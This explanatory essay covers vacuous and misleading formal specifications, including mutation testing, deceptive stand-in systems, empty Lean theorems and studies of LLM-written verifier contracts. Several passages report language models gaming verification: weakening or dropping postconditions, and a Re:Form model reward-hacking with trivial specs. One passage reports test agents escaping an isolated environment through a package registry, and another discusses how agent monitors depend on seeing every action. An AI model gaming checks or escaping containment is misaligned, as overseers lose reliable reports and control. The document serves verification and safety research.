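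They found ten bugs in the specifications of the six real systems, but mutation gave the first hint for only two. Five came from a much simpler check, which reads the specification and flags any input or output that the postconditions don't mention. It takes about 300 lines of code and doesn't run the verifier, so it makes sense to try it first.

Small proofs about particular cases revealed the remaining three bugs. For example, a specification of sorting should reject the output [42, 500] for the input [42, 1, 500], because the 1 is missing. If the verifier can prove that the specification accepts this output, the specification has a bug. Developers can use this technique before writing the implementation.

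The three bugs were in the specification of one of the Ethereum protocols. One made the modeled attacker too weak, because it couldn't reuse signatures from some kinds of message. The other two allowed things that the specification should have forbidden, one in the attacker model and one in a function that honest participants can also call. The bugs roughly cancelled out, so the proof of the whole protocol passed. When Goldweber and colleagues corrected the first bug, the proof failed.

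### Are mutants like real faults?

A common objection to mutation testing is that real faults don't look like mutants. Programmers misunderstand requirements or forget whole cases, while a typical mutant changes one operator.

Amaral and colleagues dealt with part of this by studying real faults. They collected 1,475 changes to public Dafny projects that looked like bug fixes, and reversed them to see what mistakes the programmers had made. From these they derived ten new kinds of mutant. One uses the wrong field of a record, so that, for example, a program multiplies an item's price by itself instead of by the number in stock. The specifications caught significantly fewer of the new mutants than of the traditional ones, so a high score on traditional mutants may overstate how strong a specification is.

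A mutant can also be informative without being realistic. Nobody is likely to write a method for finding common elements that always returns an empty list, but the mutant shows that the specification allows such a method and would also allow a more plausible mistake, such as skipping the last element.

Neither reply helps when the specification is based on a misunderstanding. Maji (2026), in *When Verification Is Not Agreement*, had one language model turn the eligibility criteria for clinical trials into Dafny specifications, while another wrote code to satisfy them. When both models received the same ready-made list of criteria, the code verified on the first attempt for 50 of 52 documents, and the mutation check caught every mutant. Maji doesn't count this as a success, because the models could not disagree about the criteria. When two copies of the same model each worked from the original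 text, the code verified for only 59% of the documents that allowed a fair comparison.

The first result has the same weakness as mutant 10 in the gate example. If the shared list set the minimum age to 16 instead of 18, the specification and the code would both use 16. A mutant with a minimum of 17 would still fail, and the mutation score would be perfect despite the error.

### Three stand-ins

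Mutants are small changes to a system written in good faith. Another useful test is to replace the whole system with one nobody would want to deploy. Three such stand-ins are useful for the tool-call gate. The first does nothing. The second counts each call, tosses a coin to decide whether to execute it, and logs what it executes. The third is deliberately harmful: it executes every call but logs only the permitted ones.

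| Property | Does nothing | Random | Harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| The step count is never negative | holds | holds | holds |
| Every logged call is permitted | holds | fails | holds |
| Every executed call is permitted | holds | fails | fails |
| Every permitted call is executed | fails | fails | holds |

The gate that does nothing satisfies all three original properties. This is common with safety properties, because a system that never acts does few of the bad things they rule out. Removing runs from a system can't break a property either, since the property still allows all the runs that remain. Chockler and colleagues note that an empty system, which has no runs, satisfies every property about what must hold on all runs.

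A system can violate some safety properties by doing nothing. If reviewers ignore flagged answers, for example, the system violates the safety property "A reviewer looks at every flagged answer within ten steps." Inaction can also be dangerous, as when a brake controller never brakes.

Real specifications have this problem too. Goldweber and colleagues found that a server that always returned an error would satisfy the file server's specification. They also found that an Amazon encryption library's specification allowed an encryption function that returned a single zero byte for every message, although the library's actual code appeared to be correct.

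The remedy is to pair the safety property with a usefulness requirement. Here, the gate must execute every permitted call (the last row of the table). This requirement is not enough by itself, because the harmful gate satisfies it by executing every call. But a gate that satisfies both of the last two properties must execute exactly the permitted calls, which rules out all three stand-ins.

The random stand-in is a good test for tautologies. A verifier doesn't need to sample random values, because it can consider every possible outcome at once. For the risk monitor, this means replacing the scoring code with a function that may return any number from 0 to 1. If a property of the score still holds, as the range theorem does, it holds for every monitor whose scores lie in that range, including the best and the worst.

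The harmful stand-in takes more imagination, and it works best if its author tries to do as much damage as possible while satisfying the property. The gate in the table, for example, satisfies the property about logged calls by keeping forbidden calls out of the log. If someone builds a harmful system that satisfies the property, the property shouldn't count as evidence against that harm.

### A compressor that changes nothing

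The theorem about the Lean version of zlib is that decompressing compressed data gives back the original. It would still hold if the compressor and decompressor both returned their input unchanged, even though the data would never get smaller.

*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, a blog post by someone who tested the program, says that the project's proofs also cover DEFLATE (the compressed format that zlib uses), Huffman coding (the method that gives common symbols shorter codes) and a checksum. A proof that the decompressor follows the DEFLATE format would rule out the pair of functions that change nothing, because most files aren't valid DEFLATE data. That proof would still allow an encoder that stores every file uncompressed.

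The obvious usefulness requirement, that the output always be smaller than the input, can't be met. There are 2ⁿ different files of n bits but only 2ⁿ − 1 shorter ones, so a compressor that shrank every file would have to turn two different files into the same output, and the decompressor could restore only one of them. A more sensible requirement would limit how much larger a file can get. The developers would need a proof to establish that limit for every file, and measurements to find out how well the program compresses typical files.

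The blog's author also had an AI agent attack the program with more than 105 million test runs. The agent found no memory errors in the program's own Lean code, but it found a way to crash the part that reads ZIP archives. A 156-byte file could be labeled as containing several exabytes of data, and the program would try to reserve that much memory. The archive reader had no theorems, so replacing it with any of the three stand-ins would not have made any proof fail.

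## Reading a theorem checked by a proof assistant

Anyone who read the theorems about the Lean version of zlib would have known that none of them covered ZIP archives. Reading theorems takes practice, because a statement in Lean can depend on definitions in many other files, and a theorem's name can imply a stronger result than the theorem states. But the reader can usually skip the proof, which is the longest part.

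When Lean accepts a theorem, its kernel has checked that the statement follows from the definitions, hypotheses and axioms behind it. *Validating a Lean Proof*, in the Lean Language Reference, distinguishes whether a theorem has a valid proof from what its statement means, and the kernel checks only the first. Proof checkers can have bugs, and *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) recounts how AI models helped find several in Lean's kernel in 2026. But accepting an invalid proof is a different problem from proving a statement that constrains nothing.

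It makes sense to read a formal result in this order:

1. The final statement. Put it into ordinary words and ignore its name.
2. Every definition it uses, and the definitions behind those, down to the ones that a trusted library supplies.
3. The hypotheses. Ask whether anything could satisfy all of them together.
4. The axioms, which need not appear in the statement.
5. The link between the objects in the theorem and the system that people will run.

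A reader who finds at the first step that the theorem is about the wrong thing can stop there.

### Four empty results that Lean accepts

Suppose the risk monitor writes each answer it checks to a numbered slot in a log. Its developers want to prove that the log never loses an answer if no two answers share a slot. In Lean, `∀` means "for all", `¬` means "not", and the proof comes after `:=`.

```
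theorem log_complete (slot : Nat → Nat) (Lost : Nat → Prop)
    (noSharing : ∀ a b, slot a ≠ slot b) :
    ∀ a, ¬ Lost a :=
  fun a _ => noSharing a a rfl
```

In words, if the slots of a and b are different for all answers a and b, then no answer is lost. The developers forgot to require that a and b be different answers. If both are answer 7, the hypothesis requires that answer's slot to differ from itself. No log can satisfy that, so any conclusion follows. `Lost` is also undefined and can stand for any property, so the same proof would work if `Lost` meant "harmful".

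The next example has a problem in a definition. The developers use whole numbers as scores and call a monitor safe if there is a threshold that every harmful answer's score reaches. The symbol `∃` means "there is".

```
def Safe (Harmful : String → Prop) (risk : String → Nat) : Prop :=
  ∃ threshold : Nat, ∀ answer : String,
    Harmful answer → risk answer ≥ threshold

theorem monitor_safe (Harmful : String → Prop) (risk : String → Nat) :
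    Safe Harmful risk :=
  ⟨0, fun _ _ => Nat.zero_le _⟩
```

Every score is at least 0, so a threshold of 0 works for every monitor. Someone who read only the last theorem would read that the monitor is safe and might not check further. One clue that the theorem constrains nothing is that it applies to any function `risk` and doesn't refer to the monitor the developers built.

A theorem can also hand back one of its own assumptions:

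```
structure Gate where
  permitted : String → Prop
  executed : String → Prop
  sound : ∀ call, executed call → permitted call

theorem gate_sound (g : Gate) :
    ∀ call, g.executed call → g.permitted call :=
  g.sound
```

This theorem states that a gate executes only permitted calls, but the definition of `Gate` already requires a proof of exactly that, named `sound`. The assumption is easy to miss because it appears in the structure rather than among the theorem's hypotheses. Such a structure can still be good design. Constructing a `Gate` from a particular program requires proving `sound` for that program, which may be difficult and well worth doing. The reader should check that the files construct a `Gate` somewhere, because otherwise they prove nothing about any particular gate.

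The last example has a perfectly good theorem about the wrong program.

```
inductive Call where
  | read | send | delete

def allowed : Call → Bool
  | .read => true
  | _ => false

theorem never_deletes : allowed .delete = false := rfl
```

The gate that the company runs is in Python:

```
def allowed(call):
    return call.name == "read" or call.user == "admin"
```

The Lean version of the code doesn't model users, so it can't represent an agent that gains access to an administrator's account and deletes everything. A language model can easily cause this problem if the real code is too complicated for it and it proves the theorem about its own simplified version instead.

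In July 2026, AI agents under test at OpenAI escaped from an isolated environment and attacked the company Hugging Face because the testers' model of the environment didn't match the real one. The agents got out through the package registry. Kang and Kim (2026) point out in *Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁* that the testers had treated the registry as a channel for fetching software packages, but it could also send other kinds of requests. Nobody had proved the environment safe, but Kang and Kim argue that even with a valid safety proof for the testers' model, the agents would still have escaped.

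Developers can narrow this gap by writing the software in Lean itself, as with zlib, so that the theorem is about the program people run. They still have to trust the compiler. Amazon Web Services uses a different method for Cedar, its language for access rules. According to Lean's website, the company's engineers prove properties of a Lean model and then run differential tests, which give the model and the production code the same inputs and compare the results. These tests would expose the missing administrator if one of the inputs included an administrator.

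### Witnesses and counterexamples

A non-vacuity witness is a proved example of something that meets a theorem's hypotheses. For the log, with the hypothesis corrected, it takes two lines:

```
example : ∃ slot : Nat → Nat, ∀ a b : Nat, a ≠ b → slot a ≠ slot b :=
  ⟨fun n => n, fun _ _ h => h⟩
```

The witness is the log with answer n in slot n. The developers could never have finished this proof for the original hypothesis, and would have discovered the mistake while trying.

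One witness has to satisfy all the hypotheses together, and it helps if the witness resembles the real system. An agent that never acts may satisfy every hypothesis of a theorem about agents. That would show that the hypotheses are consistent, but not that any useful agent satisfies them. The best witness is the real system itself, because the theorem doesn't apply to a system that fails its hypotheses.

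A proved counterexample does the same job for the conclusion, by showing that some bad system fails the property. Here is a stricter definition for the monitor, where `↔` means "if and only if", followed by a counterexample:

```
def Separates (Harmful : String → Prop) (risk : String → Nat) : Prop :=
  ∃ threshold : Nat, ∀ answer : String,
    Harmful answer ↔ risk answer ≥ threshold

theorem zero_fails (Harmful : String → Prop) (a b : String)
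    (ha : Harmful a) (hb : ¬ Harmful b) :
    ¬ Separates Harmful (fun _ => 0) :=
  fun ⟨_, h⟩ => hb ((h b).mpr ((h a).mp ha))
```

If at least one answer is harmful and at least one isn't, the monitor that scores everything 0 fails the new definition. Stating this as the theorem `zero_fails` makes the stand-in test permanent. If somebody later weakens `Separates` so that the zero monitor passes, `zero_fails` becomes false and its proof stops compiling, so the developers find out the same day.

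Without tests of the formal statement, people tend to notice only mistakes that make it too strong. The Xena Project gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem in which aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for natural numbers a, b and c when n is at least 3. In Lean the natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. Anyone who tried to prove it would get stuck and look for the error. A mistake that makes a statement too weak just makes it easier to prove.

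A successful proof can rule out some faulty definitions but not others. The Xena Project considers the machine-checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups by far the strongest evidence that its thousands of lines of definitions are right. That seems fair for one kind of error. The classification says that every finite simple group is on a certain list, so if a faulty definition had left a real group off the list, the theorem would be false and nobody could have proved it. But the proof would be trivial if a definition were so loose that every group counted as being on the list, so somebody still has to read the definitions to rule that out.

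### Axioms and trusted statements

In Lean, the command `#print axioms`, followed by a theorem's name, lists the axioms the theorem depends on. The three standard axioms are `propext`, `Classical.choice` and `Quot.sound`, which most mathematics in Lean uses freely. If the list includes `sorryAx`, some part of the proof is missing. Any other name needs an explanation, because an author can declare anything as an axiom, including the claim that the monitor works.

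The command doesn't examine hypotheses or definitions, so it would show nothing suspicious for any of the four empty results above. The list can also change for unimportant reasons. *The Footprint Moved*, an audit by the website Artificial Wasteland of its own Lean files, reports a one-line theorem about even numbers that gained `Classical.choice` when Lean went from 4.35.0 to 4.36.0, although the theorem's text and meaning stayed the same.

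Names and notation can mislead too. The Lean community's *Did you prove it?* warns that anyone can write a complicated statement, call it `TheRiemannHypothesis` and prove it. Authors can also override Lean's standard definitions of the natural numbers and their operations, so that a statement looks like Fermat's Last Theorem but means something else.

A program called comparator guards against this. Someone writes the intended statement in a separate, trusted file. Comparator builds the proposed proof in a sandbox, exports it, and checks that the proved theorem matches the trusted statement. The Lean Language Reference recommends comparator for high-risk cases, and it groups unreviewed AI-generated proofs with deliberately deceptive ones. Comparator can't detect a mistake in the trusted file itself, which is a good reason for a person to write that file with as little AI help as possible.

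Taking the statement from a shared library is safer still. The maintainers of Mathlib, Lean's mathematics library, have checked its statements of several famous theorems and conjectures. For results Mathlib doesn't cover, the Lean community requires an expert to confirm that the formal statement matches the claim. This can be a lot of work. According to the Xena Project, one formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, needed more than 10,000 lines on top of Mathlib.

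### Checking the statement of the Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a 17-million-line Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis. The hypothesis says that every complex number where the zeta function ζ equals zero has real part ½, apart from the "trivial" zeros at −2, −4, −6 and so on.

The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified both the statement and the proof. Several programs checked the 17 million lines. The statement was already in Mathlib, where experts in Lean and number theory had vetted it. In words, if ζ is zero at a complex number s, and s is neither a trivial zero nor 1, then the real part of s is ½.

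In Lean, the condition about trivial zeros is `¬∃ n : ℕ, s = -2 * (n + 1)`, which means that s does not equal −2(n + 1) for any natural number n. Natural numbers in Lean start at 0, so this excludes exactly −2, −4, −6 and so on.

The condition that s is not 1 would be redundant in ordinary mathematics, where ζ has no value at 1. But a function in Lean must have a value everywhere, so Mathlib's ζ has one there too, about −0.977. Loeffler and Stoll (2025), in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, report that their first formal statement lacked this condition. If Mathlib's value at 1 were 0, that first statement would be trivially false, since the real part of 1 isn't ½. Because the value isn't 0, the condition makes no difference, and Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* has a Lean proof that the versions with and without it are equivalent.

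*The Twenty Lines* tests Mathlib's statement of the Riemann hypothesis by deleting one condition at a time and looking for counterexamples. Without the condition that excludes trivial zeros, s = −2 is a counterexample, so the condition is needed. But this test doesn't show whether a condition excludes too much. Suppose the condition had ℂ in place of ℕ, so that n could be any complex number. Every s equals −2(n + 1) for some complex n, so the condition would rule out every s, and the statement could be proved in a few lines. Deleting the faulty condition would still make −2 a counterexample, so the test would miss the error. A non-vacuity witness would expose it. ζ has a zero near ½ + 14.13i, which meets all the conditions as Mathlib states them but fails the faulty one.

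The certifiers also had to check that Alpöge's theorem used this definition and not a similar one. They wrote the statement in a file that imports only Mathlib, and two independent tools confirmed that this statement matched the theorem in the proof. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) reports that the compiled Mathlib files used for the proof were byte-for-byte identical to the official ones, so nobody had changed the definition of ζ, and that the theorem depended only on the three standard axioms.

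Five days after the original release, a colleague of Alpöge's posted a much shorter version of the proof. Its statements have the same text as the original's but use a different version of Mathlib. According to Artificial Wasteland, Sutherland found that the top-level definitions agreed but some lower ones differed, and noted that nobody had formally checked that the two versions were equivalent. This gives little reason to doubt the result, since mathematicians had vetted the library at every stage. A developer who proves a theorem about harmful answers has no such library to import, so readers have to check the definitions themselves.

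### Papers that disclose what Lean checked

Authors can save readers much of this work by saying what their formal results leave out, though this is easy to get wrong even with good intentions. In the audit that found the changed axioms, six proof checkers accepted all 26 of the website's Lean files, but Artificial Wasteland also found thirteen statements on its pages that went beyond what the files proved.

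*The Replicator-Optimization Mechanism* (Farzulla, 2026) models how the shares of different types, such as strategies or institutions, change in a population. Its Lean files contain 36 theorems, a count the appendix calls "an inventory, not a strength metric". Some of the lemmas only unfold definitions that the author stipulated, such as one showing that a path compared with itself has zero discrepancy.

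The appendix also clarifies that the theorem `rom_simplex_invariant` proves only that the changes in the shares add up to zero. Its name misleadingly suggests that the shares always remain valid, meaning that they add up to 1 and none is negative. Changes that add up to zero could still produce shares of 1.2 and −0.2. The paper's main theorem about where the shares end up has a proof on paper but not in Lean.

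Two of the smaller theorems are more useful than they look. The model assumes a table of transfers between types in which every row adds up to 1. One theorem shows that the table with no transfers meets this assumption, which makes it a witness, though a very simple one. Another shows that a model of rock-paper-scissors fails a condition used elsewhere in the paper, so that condition isn't always true.

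Bobadilla-Suarez, Suh and Fortin (2026), in *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint*, ask whether an AI coding agent can keep improving its work if its underlying model never changes. They used Lean to check their algebra, and they say that it can't check their modelling assumptions. The result depends mostly on those assumptions. One is that an unchanged model puts an upper limit on the quality of anything the agent can produce, whatever tools surround the model. They conclude that the agent's work levels off at or below that limit, which adds little to the assumption.

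Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues also show that if every round of revision improves quality by at least some fixed amount, quality grows without limit. But the paper first defines quality on a scale from 0 to 1, where no agent could meet that condition forever. Gains of 0.01 per round, for example, would reach the maximum within 100 rounds. The result can apply only to a measure of quality with no maximum, and the researchers do identify the fixed maximum as the assumption that an open-ended goal would violate.

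Lean was still useful to them because it refuted their conjecture that choosing the best of several agents' answers could beat the best single agent. In the counterexample, two agents can each reach only one answer, and their answers are different but equally good.

*Alignment Contracts for Agentic Security Systems* (David, Guarnieri and Gervais, 2026) distinguishes most clearly between proof and deployment. It describes a monitor for AI agents that look for security holes in a client's systems. A contract might limit the agent to reading pages on subdomains of example.com, with at most 10,000 requests. The monitor checks each action against the contract before it happens. The main theorem is that everything the monitor lets through satisfies the contract, even if an attacker has taken control of the agent.

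The theorem follows almost directly from how the monitor works, since the monitor admits an action only if the contract allows it given the actions so far. The theorem still rules something out, because a monitor that didn't count requests would fail to satisfy it. But whether it protects a client depends mainly on what David and colleagues call the Effect Observability Assumption, that every relevant action reaches the monitor before it happens. They separate the derivation, which Lean's kernel checks, from its application to a real deployment, which needs this and other explicit assumptions.

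The paper also explains how the assumption could fail in practice. A monitor in the operating system's kernel can see which server the agent contacts, but encryption hides whether the agent is reading a page or submitting a form. To enforce the rule about reading, the company has to put the monitor where it can see requests before they are encrypted, such as in the tool the agent uses to make them.

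## Specifications written by language models

The empty Lean theorems above were mistakes, because the developers wanted to prove something stronger. A language model asked for code that verifies can produce an equally empty result while doing exactly what it was asked. A program verifier checks a function against its contract, which is a precondition and a postcondition. If the model writes both the code and the contract, it can get them accepted by writing better code or by weakening the contract, which is easier. In Dafny it can omit the postcondition altogether, as in the binary search that verified without one.

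Many studies still score models by their verification rate, the share of outputs that the verifier accepts. This can favour weak contracts, because demanding ones are harder to prove. *VerusEval* compares several systems that write contracts for Rust programs, including AutoVerus and StarVerus. With GPT-4o as the underlying model, the verifier accepted 77.0% of AutoVerus's outputs and 73.4% of StarVerus's. But almost 13% of AutoVerus's contracts had a postcondition that was provably always true, against 0.4% of StarVerus's. AutoVerus normally writes proofs for contracts that people supply, so *VerusEval* had to adapt it for this comparison.

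### What "verified" can mean

Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026), in *Verified but Vacuous*, argue that a single verification rate hides three separate questions:

1. Did the verifier accept the program?
2. Does the contract refer to the specification? Some systems write the specification in a separate file, and a postcondition can use the definitions there or ignore them.
3. Does the specification capture what the user asked for?

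Their example is a function that should return the largest number in a list. A Dafny program for which only the first answer is yes could look like this:

```
predicate MaxCorrect(nums: seq<int>, m: int) {
  m in nums && forall x :: x in nums ==> x <= m
}

method Max(nums: seq<int>) returns (m: int)
{
  m := 0;
}
```

The predicate correctly defines a maximum, but the method never promises to return one, so Dafny has almost nothing to prove. In the next version the method does refer to the predicate, but the predicate is too weak:

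```
predicate MaxCorrect(nums: seq<int>, m: int) {
  m >= 0
}

method Max(nums: seq<int>) returns (m: int)
  ensures MaxCorrect(nums, m)
{
  m := 0;
}
```

For the list [5, 3, 7] this method returns 0, and its postcondition is true.

Vempaty and colleagues answer the second question with a simple check on the program text. Suppose a method has the postconditions E₁ to Eₙ. Let Preds(S) be the predicates and functions that the specification S defines, and let Ids(Eᵢ) be the names that appear in Eᵢ. The method passes if

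n ≥ 1 ∧ ∃i ∃p ∈ Preds(S) : p ∈ Ids(Eᵢ)

A method passes the check if at least one of its postconditions uses a name from the specification. The check also requires the method to have at least one postcondition (n ≥ 1). This is redundant here, but it would matter if every postcondition had to use such a name, because a method with no postconditions would then pass vacuously. The check takes less than 10 milliseconds and rejects the first program above but not the second.

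They applied it to a rebuilt version of Li and colleagues' 2025 system, which writes programs in Dafny and translates them into Python. The rebuilt version used Claude Opus 4.7 on three sets of programming problems.

| | HumanEval | LeetCodeDataset | LiveCodeBench v6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programs written | 1,640 | 2,280 | 10,550 |
| Accepted by Dafny | 99.1% | 97.2% | 92.2% |
| Share of accepted programs with any postcondition | 5.3% | 9.6% | about 11% |
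| Share of accepted programs whose contract refers to the specification | 1.9% | 2.7% | 2.3% |

Most of the drop comes from missing postconditions, which the prompt may explain. The examples Li and colleagues gave the model contain tests with expected outputs but no postconditions. Dafny assumes the outputs match during verification and checks them when the program runs. The model may have copied this pattern, but the study has no experiment that tests this explanation against others.

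The 1.9% is harder to interpret than the 5.3%, because a contract that doesn't refer to the specification isn't necessarily empty. A postcondition such as `ensures r == 2 * x` can describe a function completely without using any name from the specification. Most of the programs (92.6%) passed HumanEval's basic tests, but those tests were almost the only evidence that the programs gave the right answers. For most of them, the proofs established little more than that the program would finish without certain errors.

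Vempaty and colleagues also tested their own system, which rejects any component that fails the check. On MBPP-Rust, a set of Rust problems, 124 of 1,080 fully verified programs (11.48%) still failed hidden tests, as did 229 of 1,545 (14.82%) on the LeetCode problems from *VeriContest*, a benchmark by Xie, Pawagi and colleagues (2026). A weak specification could explain these failures, but so could an error in translating Dafny into Rust, a faulty test or a program that ran out of time.

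A verified program can also pass the hidden tests with a weak contract. On the LeetCode problems, 1,316 verified programs passed those tests, but only 535 of them also passed the benchmark's full set of checks, which examine the contract as well as the code.

### Contracts that accept wrong answers

In *Spec-Harness*, Misu, Lopes and colleagues (2026) gave six language models finished Java methods and asked them to add contracts. Together with two older tools, the models produced 14,936 outputs that the verifier OpenJML accepted. Of these, 3,395 (22.7%) had no postcondition, including 1,888 with no annotations at all. In 840 outputs (5.6%), the model had changed the code, so the verifier had checked a different program. Some outputs had both faults, and 25.7% had at least one.

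One model wrote a contract for a method called `changeCase` that constrains the method but is still inadequate. The method switches the case of letters and returns any other character unchanged. The contract's precondition is too strong because it allows only characters from "A" to "z", which excludes valid inputs such as "+". Its postcondition is too weak because it requires only that a lowercase letter become some capital letter, so turning "a" into "Q" would satisfy it. OpenJML still accepts the contract.

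To find such faults automatically, Misu and colleagues replace the body of the method with a fixed input and output and ask OpenJML about that one case. They score each contract on four questions:

- Does the postcondition accept right outputs?
- Does it reject wrong ones?
- Does the precondition admit valid inputs?
- Does it reject inputs on which the method fails?

For each case, OpenJML tries to prove both that the contract accepts it and that the contract rejects it. If neither proof succeeds, the case is left out of the score, so a contract isn't marked down for the solver's limits. The contract's author can also tell from a low score which clause to change and whether to weaken or strengthen it. For `changeCase`, that would mean weakening the precondition and strengthening the postcondition.

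The study scored 14,934 contracts, after excluding two for a method whose output couldn't be parsed. Only about 35.6% accepted at least three quarters of the right outputs and rejected at least three quarters of the wrong ones. Two experienced Java programmers rated 100 of the contracts as adequate or not, and the automatic verdict matched theirs for 67.

Houdini, one of the older tools, had the highest verification rate in the study. It generates many candidate conditions from templates and deletes those that the verifier refutes. OpenJML accepted its contracts for 94.2% of the methods in one benchmark and 66.9% in another, but only 2% and 0% of the methods got an adequate contract. This happened because a verifier assumes the precondition when it checks a method, so it never refutes one, and contradictory preconditions accumulate. In 90.7% of Houdini's accepted contracts with a postcondition,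 the precondition rejected every valid input in the tests. Houdini doesn't learn and isn't rewarded for acceptance, so keeping whatever the verifier fails to refute was enough to produce empty contracts.

### Contracts that copy a bug

A contract can also be precise and wrong. Suppose a function should return the larger of two numbers but returns the smaller. A weak contract might require only that the result be one of the two. A wrong contract would require the smaller one, because its author described the code instead of the requirement. The function would pass verification against either contract, but a contract that required the larger number would expose the bug.

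Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?*, gave three language models 903 incorrect C programs that people had submitted to programming contests. They included the problem description with each program and asked for a contract, without mentioning that the program was wrong. Only about a quarter of the programs received a contract that matched the description and failed verification, as it should. Most of the other contracts had syntax errors, failed verification for the wrong reasons or were too complex to classify.

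A small number of the wrong programs passed verification, and more of their contracts were misled than weak for all three models: 48 misled and 35 weak for GPT-5.4-mini, 27 and 6 for GPT-5.5, and 36 and 33 for DeepSeek-v4-pro. The split is uncertain because Wang and colleagues classified the contracts by checking them while the faulty programs ran on contest tests, and their classifications agreed only moderately with human judgments on a sample. A verified program can't violate its postcondition on inputs that the precondition allows, so running it reveals a copied bug only indirectly.

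Misled contracts are dangerous because they look strong. They can even get a perfect mutation score. For example, a clinical-trial specification would get one if it had the same wrong minimum age as the code.

The same study shows how the verification rate can encourage copying. For 500 correct programs, the models' contracts verified 22.7% of the time when the models were given only the code, but 18.5% when they were also given the problem description. One problem asks for the number of cells in a diamond shape that grows by one layer at a time, and the program returns 2n(n − 1) + 1. Given only the code, GPT-5.5 copied this formula into the postcondition. The verifier proved it immediately, and would have done so just as easily if the formula had been wrong. Given the description too, GPT-5.5 defined the number layer by layer, as the problem does, and the verifier couldn't prove that this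 definition agrees with the formula. The second contract therefore counts as a failure, even though it gives more information about whether the program is right.

### Comparing the detectors

These studies and others use five kinds of check to find bad contracts.

| Detector | What it costs | Main blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| Pattern check | Milliseconds, with no solver | A meaningless condition with the right name |
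| Triviality check by a solver | One proof attempt each for the precondition and the postcondition | Any contract that excludes something, however little |
| Right and wrong outputs | A set of test cases with trusted answers | Wrong outputs that nobody included |
| Comparison with a reference contract | A contract written by an expert, and several proof attempts | Mistakes in the reference |
| Review by a language model | One or more model calls | Anything the reviewer misreads, since nothing checks its opinion |

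Pattern checks work best when the model isn't supposed to write the specification. *AxDafny* (Breen, Letson and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that gives the model a Dafny specification and has it write the code and the proof. After each attempt, a script confirms that the original preconditions and postconditions remain and searches for markers that skip a proof, such as `assume` and `{:axiom}`. The model could pass both checks by keeping the line `ensures MaxCorrect(nums, m)` but rewriting `MaxCorrect` so that it is always true. A second language model therefore reviews the file for such tricks. A script could catch this one by also comparing the definitions with the originals, and the rules for scoring the final results do forbid changing them.

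The supplied specifications seem to have been strong enough to prevent wrong answers. On the easy and medium problems, Breen and colleagues obtained 127 verified programs and ran them on the original contest tests. Of these, 38 passed, and the other 89 ran out of time or memory, which the specifications didn't limit. This is encouraging but not conclusive, because a program that ran out of time might have given a wrong answer if it had kept running.

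A solver can prove that a precondition is always false or a postcondition always true. Such a proof is conclusive, but these extreme cases are rare. Of 7,081 accepted Rust contracts in *VerusEval*, this check flagged only 104, while test cases flagged 1,672. The check would miss, for example, a contract for a function that should return a shortest list from a collection. The contract requires the result to have the minimum length but not to come from the collection, so if the collection contains [1, 2] and [3], the function may return [9].

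Running a postcondition on wrong outputs is a good way to find such gaps. Xie and colleagues turned 85% of the postconditions in their benchmark into programs and tested them on thousands of wrong outputs. They couldn't convert some of the rest, such as conditions about every integer, because no program can try every integer. People reviewed those by hand.

The tests found 60 postconditions that accepted wrong outputs, although human experts had already been reviewing the specifications. One was for a function that returns the first and last positions of a number in a sorted list, or −1 and −1 if the number is absent. The postcondition accepted −9 and −8 because it did not require each position to be −1 or at least 0.

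The same idea applies to assertions inside a program. Le-Anh, Le and Nguyen (2026), in *Teaching Code LLMs to Reason with Intermediate Formal Specifications*, asked models to insert checks at important points in correct programs. They ran the checks on those programs and on copies with a bug. To merge overlapping intervals such as [10, 20] and [1, 100], one example program must first sort them by starting point. The check `assert len(intervals) >= 0` holds whether or not the program sorts them correctly, since no list has a negative length. A useful check would compare the starting points of neighbouring intervals. The best of three models wrote checks with valid syntax 90% of the time, but it scored 63% for checks that hold on correct runs and 26% for rejecting faulty runs.

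Test cases can still miss a great deal. In *VerusEval*, 4,749 of the accepted contracts passed every case, but the verifier could prove only 63.2% of these equivalent to a reference contract. *VerusEval* also weakened or strengthened contracts in known ways to see which changes the cases would detect. The cases detected 334 of 415 weakened postconditions. The requirement that N be greater than 0 could be removed from one precondition without any case failing, because every invalid input in the suite also broke the rule that the list have exactly N elements. For each rule, a suite should therefore include an invalid input that breaks only that rule, so that removing the rule makes a case fail.

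Checking test cases takes more work in a proof assistant, where a specification may not be executable and each case needs its own proof. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) checked test cases this way in Rocq in *How Powerful Are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?* Of 164 specifications written by the best model, 46 (28%) accepted all the right outputs and no wrong output that a model could prove acceptable. This low score may reflect the difficulty of the proofs more than the quality of the specifications. When the researchers tried the same proofs on specifications written by human experts, the best model could prove that all the right outputs were acceptable for only 50 of the 164.

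A reference contract covers every input, including those that nobody thought to test. *VerusEval* checks whether each generated precondition and postcondition implies, and is implied by, its counterpart in the reference. A failed proof doesn't establish a difference, and for more than half of the flagged contracts, failed proofs were the only evidence of one. Even a real difference may come from a flaw in the reference. In 1,599 cases, the generated contract was provably at least as strong as the reference.

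The researchers selected 61 suspicious references for review and found likely defects in 36. One reference, for finding the smallest number in an array, didn't require the result to be in the array. Eleven contracts by five models did require it, and the comparison had flagged all eleven. After the researchers corrected the reference, ten of the eleven contracts matched it.

Language models can also review specifications, and they can read the original requirement in plain language. Their reliability depends on the model and on what it sees. In *VerusEval*, a model scored each accepted contract against the code, and the scores averaged 0.93 out of 1, although fewer than half of the contracts were provably equivalent to their references. A reviewer that infers a program's purpose from its code is unlikely to object to a contract that repeats the code's errors.

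Wang and colleagues got better results when a model read the requirement, worked through the program in ordinary language and judged whether the two matched. They averaged the accuracy on correct and incorrect programs, so guessing would score 0.5. GPT-5.5 scored 0.91, while the other two models scored 0.70 and 0.77. Such a judgment addresses whether the program does what the user asked, though it is not a proof.

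### Training on verifier acceptance

Verifier acceptance is an attractive training reward because it can be computed without human labels. But *Re:Form* (2025) reports that a model trained to write Dafny specifications exploited this reward by writing weak ones that passed trivially. The researchers added a reward for specifications that assume no more than a reference specification and guarantee at least as much.

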